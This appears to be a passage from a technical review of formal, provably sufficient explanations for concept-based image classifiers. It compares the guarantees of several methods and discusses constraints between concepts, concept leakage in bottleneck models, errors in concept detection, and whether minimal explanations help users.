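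Large sufficient sets count against presenting a handful of the most activated prototypes as the full reason for a prediction. They don't contradict the three reasons that *This looks like what?* (2025), a review of prototype networks, gives for why researchers consider ProtoPNet inherently interpretable: its head is linear, its decision depends only on the prototypes, and the prototypes show meaningful parts of the training data.

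## What do the guarantees not cover?

A proof that a set of concepts is sufficient holds only for the changes the proof allows, and each method allows different changes. The table compares the methods from earlier sections and adds one more. *Hoeffding Concept Bottleneck Models with Applications to Overhead Images* (2026) extends the worst-case calculation for linear heads to heads that pass each concept through its own function and add up the results. A concept's effect can then rise and fall as its value grows, but it still doesn't depend on the other concepts, so each rival class needs only one sum. The method takes the rivals one at a time, adding concepts until the predicted class is guaranteed to beat each one, and then removes any concept that has become unnecessary.

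| Method | What stays fixed | What may vary | Assumptions | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stored rules, Debot and colleagues | The concepts in the constraint | All other concepts, present or absent, and the choice of rule | The model rounds concept values | The excluded class never wins |
| Weighted sum, Hoarau and colleagues | Exact values of the chosen neurons | Every other neuron, from 0 to 1 | Linear head, bounded values | Same class |
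| One function per concept | Exact values of the chosen concepts | Every other concept, from 0 to 1 | The head only adds up the functions | Same class |
| Prototypes, Soria and colleagues | Chosen similarities or distances | The other similarities, within limits that the fixed ones imply | Valid limits | Same class for every image that meets the condition |
| Erasure, Canizales and colleagues | Chosen concepts in one image's representation | Every other concept, left as it is or erased | Restoring a concept never changes the prediction away from the original | Same class for edited versions of that image |
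| Dataset averages, Bassan and colleagues | Chosen features | The other features, as they vary in the dataset | The dataset represents the inputs of interest | Same class with a stated average probability |
| Reconstruction bounds, Kůr and colleagues | Nothing | The input, over a stated distribution | A limit on how much the head magnifies differences | A bound on the average error of the contributions |

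The last two guarantees concern averages, so they can hold even if the explanation is badly wrong for one particular photograph.

### Three meanings of "sufficient"

In the made-up classifier from the section on weighted sums, the warbler's lead over the sparrow was −0.5 + 3 × patch − 2 × stripes + 2 × pale belly, and the photograph had values of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.9 for these concepts. The same prediction has different abductive explanations depending on which values the other concepts may take.

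| What the other concepts may do | Abductive explanations |
|---|---|
| Take any value from 0 to 1 | patch and stripes; patch and belly; stripes and belly |
| The same, except that stripes can't exceed 0.7 when the patch is at 0.8 | patch; stripes and belly |
| Keep their value or drop to 0 | patch; belly |

The second row simulates the limits in a prototype network, where knowing one similarity restricts the values another can take. The third row simulates erasure. In that row the patch is enough, because erasing the stripes can only help the warbler and the patch makes up for losing the belly.

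Another photograph could have the same patch, a fully striped wing and a dark belly. Its lead would be −0.5 + 2.4 − 2 = −0.1, so the classifier would predict a sparrow. Unlike a prototype explanation, an explanation based on erasure doesn't rule this out, because it describes only what had to stay in one photograph's representation.

Canizales and colleagues define erasure as removing one concept while leaving all the others unchanged, but they note that real procedures may alter the others too. One of their three procedures for erasing concepts, SPLiCE, rebuilds the representation from a short list of concepts. In VGG19, one of the image networks they tested, this rebuilding often changed the prediction before they had erased anything, so they didn't use SPLiCE there.

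### Concepts that depend on one another

The first row of the small table treats every combination of values as possible, but real concepts are correlated. *Understanding Inter-Concept Relationships in Concept-Based Models* (Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik, 2024) gives the example that birds with grey wings tend to have grey tails. A proof that has to hold for every combination may therefore need extra concepts to rule out combinations that no real bird has.

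*Abductive Explanations of Classifiers under Constraints* (Cooper and Amgoud, 2024) studies the effect of taking such dependencies into account. Suppose every animal with feathers has wings, and consider two crude classifiers. One predicts "bird" if it detects feathers or wings, and the other checks only for feathers.

| Feathers | Wings | Example | "Feathers or wings" | "Feathers" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
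| no | no | dog | not a bird | not a bird |
| no | yes | bat | bird | not a bird |
| yes | no | impossible | bird | bird |
| yes | yes | robin | bird | bird |

For the first classifier, the only abductive explanation of "not a bird" for the dog is "no feathers and no wings". "No wings" isn't enough, because an animal with feathers and no wings would count as a bird. If we exclude that impossible animal, "no wings" becomes sufficient. Cooper and Amgoud prove that, in general, every ordinary abductive explanation contains one that is sufficient over the possible inputs.

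But excluding impossible combinations can also produce misleading explanations. The second classifier never uses wings, and the ordinary explanation for the dog is "no feathers". Over the possible animals, "no wings" is also sufficient, because an animal without wings can't have feathers. Cooper and Amgoud call such an explanation superfluous, and they call others redundant. For the robin and the first classifier, "feathers" and "wings" are both sufficient, but "feathers" is redundant because it covers only animals that "wings" already covers.

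The number of such explanations can grow exponentially with the number of concepts. Suppose a classifier copies the last of 21 concepts, and that concept is present exactly when at least 10 of the other 20 are. For an input with all 21 concepts, any 10 of the first 20 form an abductive explanation over the possible inputs. The prediction therefore has 184,756 explanations besides the last concept itself, even though the classifier uses only that concept.

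### Preferring the more general explanation

To remove the extra explanations, Cooper and Amgoud compare how many inputs each one covers. The coverage of an explanation $E$ is the set of possible inputs that fit it:

$$\text{cov}(E) = \{x \in \mathbb{F}[\mathcal{C}] : x \text{ agrees with } E\}$$

where $\mathbb{F}[\mathcal{C}]$ is the set of inputs that satisfy the constraints. They keep a sufficient set only if no other sufficient set for the same input covers everything it covers and more. For the second classifier, "no feathers" covers the dog and the bat, while "no wings" covers only the dog, so "no feathers" remains. In the example with 21 concepts, only the explanation that names the last concept remains. A stricter version also drops unnecessary concepts from each set, and the strictest keeps one explanation from each group with the same coverage.

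These explanations are harder to find. Checking whether a set is sufficient is co-NP-complete and amounts to one search for a counterexample. Checking whether it also has the best coverage is $\Pi_2^p$-complete. Roughly, the checker has to find a reason to reject every competing set. Cooper and Amgoud show that finding one explanation takes at most as many of these checks as there are features. Removing the unnecessary features adds two ordinary solver calls per feature.

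Constraints also complicate the easy case of a linear head. The worst-case margin is calculated by setting each free concept separately to its most harmful value. If two of these concepts can't take those values together, the calculation uses a combination that can't occur, and finding the worst combination that can occur may require a solver.

Checking only a sample of inputs, such as a dataset, takes less computation. With $n$ features and $m$ inputs, Cooper and Amgoud's method finds an ordinary abductive explanation in time proportional to $mn^2$, and one with the best coverage in time proportional to $m^2n^2$. The method works for any classifier that an analyst can run, including a neural network. However, the guarantee covers only the sample, and explanations for different classes can conflict. Suppose a mouse is a mammal "because it milks its young" and an eagle isn't one "because it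 lays eggs". Both explanations pass the check if the sample has no platypus, even though a platypus does both. The intensive-care formulas of Barbiero and colleagues had the same defect, since one patient could satisfy the formulas for both recovery and non-recovery.

A better search wouldn't remove this problem. Amgoud, Cooper and Debbaoui (2024), in *Axiomatic Characterisations of Sample-based Explainers*, prove that no method that works from a sample can meet three demands at once: always give an explanation, include nothing unnecessary, and never give explanations of different classes that fit the same input. They describe methods, some of which run in polynomial time, that give up the second demand, which keeps the explanations consistent but makes them longer.

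Another response is to learn the dependencies, as *ReCBM* (2026) does with a module that reconstructs missing concepts from the ones that remain. The method ranks each concept by how much it affects the prediction and how poorly the others can replace it, then searches for a small sufficient set. A set counts as sufficient if the model predicts concepts and classes at least as well on validation data with that set as with all the concepts. This test measures average performance, so removing the other concepts may still change the prediction for an individual photograph.

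All of these methods depend on constraints that hold for the encoder's outputs, which may differ from the constraints that hold for birds. Raman and colleagues tested whether models learn known relationships between concepts. In one experiment, every handwritten digit had its own colour, so that "2" and its colour always occurred together. In concept embedding models, the closest vector to a digit's was its colour's, and vice versa, for only 87% of the concepts on average, compared with all of them in TCAV. On birds, however, both methods produced different relationships when the researchers repeated the training. These tests compare vectors rather than concept values, so they don't prove that an encoder would predict feathers without wings. But they are a reason to check that a constraint holds for the encoder's outputs before relying on it in a proof.

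A user's correction can also create a combination that the proof excluded, such as feathers without wings, and the guarantee then no longer applies.

### What a concept's value carries

A concept bottleneck model is trained so that each concept's value predicts that concept. Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025) point out in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* that nothing in the training penalises the value for also carrying other information. The value for "yellow neck patch" might be 0.95 for warblers with a patch and 0.75 for other birds with one. Both round to "present", so the model's concept accuracy is perfect, but the head can use the difference to recognise warblers, which is an example of concept leakage.

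To measure it, Almudévar and colleagues left some properties out of the concept list and tested how well a classifier could recover them. They trained one classifier to predict a withheld property $N$ from the true concepts $C$ alone, and another to predict it from the true concepts together with the model's representation $Z$. Their measure is the share of the uncertainty about $N$ that the representation removes beyond what the concepts explain:

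$$\frac{H(N \mid C) - H(N \mid C, Z)}{H(N)}$$

Here $H$ is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. A value of zero means that the representation adds nothing about the property.

Their remedy, the minimal concept bottleneck model, adds a penalty to the training. For yes-or-no concepts, it pulls each value towards 3 if the concept is present and towards −3 if it is absent, whatever else the photograph shows:

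$$\gamma \sum_j \big(z_j - t_j\big)^2, \qquad t_j = \begin{cases} 3 & \text{if concept } j \text{ is present} \\ -3 & \text{if it is absent} \end{cases}$$

A larger $\gamma$ makes the penalty stricter. The encoder also adds random noise to every value, so small differences can carry less information.

The table shows the leakage of withheld properties that are relevant to the task, and the accuracy of the class predictions. MPI3D contains pictures of objects on a robot arm, and the task was to name the object's shape. For the birds, the concepts came from 12 randomly chosen groups of attributes, and the researchers withheld the other 15 groups.

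| Model | MPI3D: leakage | MPI3D: accuracy | CIFAR-10: leakage | CIFAR-10: accuracy | Birds: leakage | Birds: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No concepts | 35.0% | 100% | 19.8% | 72.1% | 3.8% | 77.4% |
| Concept bottleneck | 28.1% | 99.9% | 18.5% | 73.8% | 3.8% | 77.6% |
| Concept embedding | 43.2% | 100% | 27.2% | 73.1% | 3.9% | 77.5% |
| Minimal bottleneck, strictest | 0.0% | 24.9% | 17.6% | 70.5% | 2.4% | 73.5% |

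The MPI3D result is the clearest evidence of leakage. An ordinary bottleneck classified nearly every shape correctly, although its concepts give little information about shape. Two other designs, whose heads receive only present-or-absent concept predictions, classified 24.2% correctly. Nearly all of the ordinary bottleneck's success must therefore have come from information that its concepts don't describe.

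The remedy was much less effective on photographs. It lowered leakage by about one percentage point on CIFAR-10, and on bird photographs the reduction was only slightly larger than the variation between runs. Almudévar and colleagues acknowledge that leakage remains difficult to remove completely for varied data. They also argue that lower accuracy isn't a flaw here, because it shows the model relies less on information outside the concepts.

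The measure can miss leakage. On another set of artificial pictures, a minimal bottleneck with a mild penalty leaked only 2.5% of the withheld floor and wall colours but named every shape correctly. Its accuracy with the strictest penalty was 30.1%, so the mild version must have kept information about shape, which wasn't among the withheld properties.

Leakage also affects interventions. When Almudévar and colleagues corrected several concepts at once in ordinary bottlenecks, the error sometimes went up, because changing a concept's value also changes any other information it carries. Minimal bottlenecks with a mild or medium penalty gained the most from corrections.

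### A correct proof with a misleading label

Suppose the head of a leaky bird classifier gives "warbler" a lead of 10 × patch − 8.5, where patch is the value of the concept "yellow neck patch". A photograph of a warbler has a patch value of 0.95, so the lead is 1. The patch is provably sufficient because no other concept enters the formula. Other birds with the patch have a value of 0.75 and a lead of −1, so the model doesn't call them warblers, although a reader will take "sufficient" to mean that it calls any bird with the patch a warbler.

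The proof is correct for the value 0.95. The error comes from replacing that value with the words "yellow neck patch", which also describe the birds at 0.75. The explanation "patch value above 0.85" would be accurate, but a reader wouldn't know how a bird at 0.8 differs from one at 0.9.

Rounding the values before they reach the head would prevent this. Every bird with a patch would then have a value of 1 for that concept, so the head couldn't use it to distinguish between them. But rounding can greatly reduce accuracy, as it does in the two designs with an accuracy of 24.2% on MPI3D, and the encoder could still pass on information by marking an absent concept as present.

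*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) argues instead that the extra information is useful and should be kept beside the concepts. It assumes that once a user has set all the concepts to their true values $C$, the model's representation consists of $C$ and a remainder $R$. Under this assumption, training the model to predict well after such corrections is equivalent to maximising the information about the class that $R$ adds to the concepts. Almudévar and colleagues suggest using a separate variable for this information in future work.

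This separation would improve formal explanations. If the prediction depends on the remainder, a sufficient set may have to include it as an unnamed item, and the reader would see that the named concepts weren't enough. In an ordinary bottleneck, the same information would be hidden in the value of "yellow neck patch".

### Is the concept in the photograph?

Even without leakage, a proof about the head takes the encoder's concept values as given. If the encoder detects a patch where there is only a leaf, the proof still shows that the detected patch guarantees the prediction "warbler".

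Sinha and Zhang collect evidence that such errors are common. Margeloiu and colleagues found in 2021 that saliency maps for individual concepts also highlight irrelevant parts of the background. In 2024 Raman and colleagues covered the part of an image that contained a concept, and bottleneck models still predicted some of the hidden concepts. Dependencies between concepts can cause this. If most grey-winged birds in the training data have grey tails, a network can predict a grey tail from the wings. A correlation that could shorten a proof can therefore also cause a false detection.

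In 2023 Sinha and colleagues showed that small, deliberate changes to an image can remove a concept from a model's output, or introduce one, without changing the predicted class. Suppose that, for the classifier from the start of this section, a change too small to see lowers the patch value from 0.8 to 0.1 and raises the belly value from 0.9 to 1. The warbler still leads, by −0.5 + 0.3 − 0.2 + 2 = 1.6. Before the change, the patch was in two of the three abductive explanations. Now the only one is "stripes and belly". Both sets of explanations are provably correct for their concept values, even though the bird is the same.

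Long explanations are especially vulnerable to detection errors. On bird photographs, Almudévar and colleagues measured an average concept accuracy of 96.3% for an ordinary bottleneck. If every concept is that accurate, all three concepts in a short explanation are correct for at least 89% of photographs. With 30 concepts and independent errors, all of them are correct for only about 32%.

Analysts can reduce the problem by comparing the concept values with labels for individual photographs, covering a concept and checking that its value drops, or choosing a model designed to tie concepts to image regions. In Sinha and Zhang's ratings of ten designs, five cope with hidden concepts, two resist small changes, and none has all six of the properties they list. These measures can show how often the encoder is right, but they don't extend the proof to the encoder. That would require a formal definition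 of a yellow neck patch in terms of pixels, as well as a solver that could handle the whole network.

### Do minimal sets help people?

Cooper and Amgoud value short explanations partly because people can process only a limited amount of information, and Soria and colleagues prefer concepts to pixels partly for the reader's sake. Both arguments are plausible, but neither is a test of whether the explanations help anyone.

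Hoarau and colleagues criticise the prototype method for relying only on numerical measures and giving users nothing to look at, but they didn't test whether their own heatmaps help people. Canizales and colleagues describe their explanations as user-friendly, but none of their five research questions is about what a person learns from them. The questions are whether the explanations carry over to other images, how many images a few of them cover, whether short ones cover more, whether the concepts are relevant and how long the computation takes.

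VisionLogic's user study, described earlier, tested boxes on photographs, so its results don't transfer to lists of concepts that provably guarantee a class.

The formally best explanation may not be the most useful. In one of Cooper and Amgoud's examples, a classifier outputs "yes" for anyone who is a woman or pregnant. For a pregnant woman, their method keeps "woman" and discards "pregnant", because "woman" covers more people. This suits someone who wants to know how widely the decision applies. But a doctor who expected pregnancy to matter might learn more from both, since together they show that the classifier would have given the same answer without the pregnancy.
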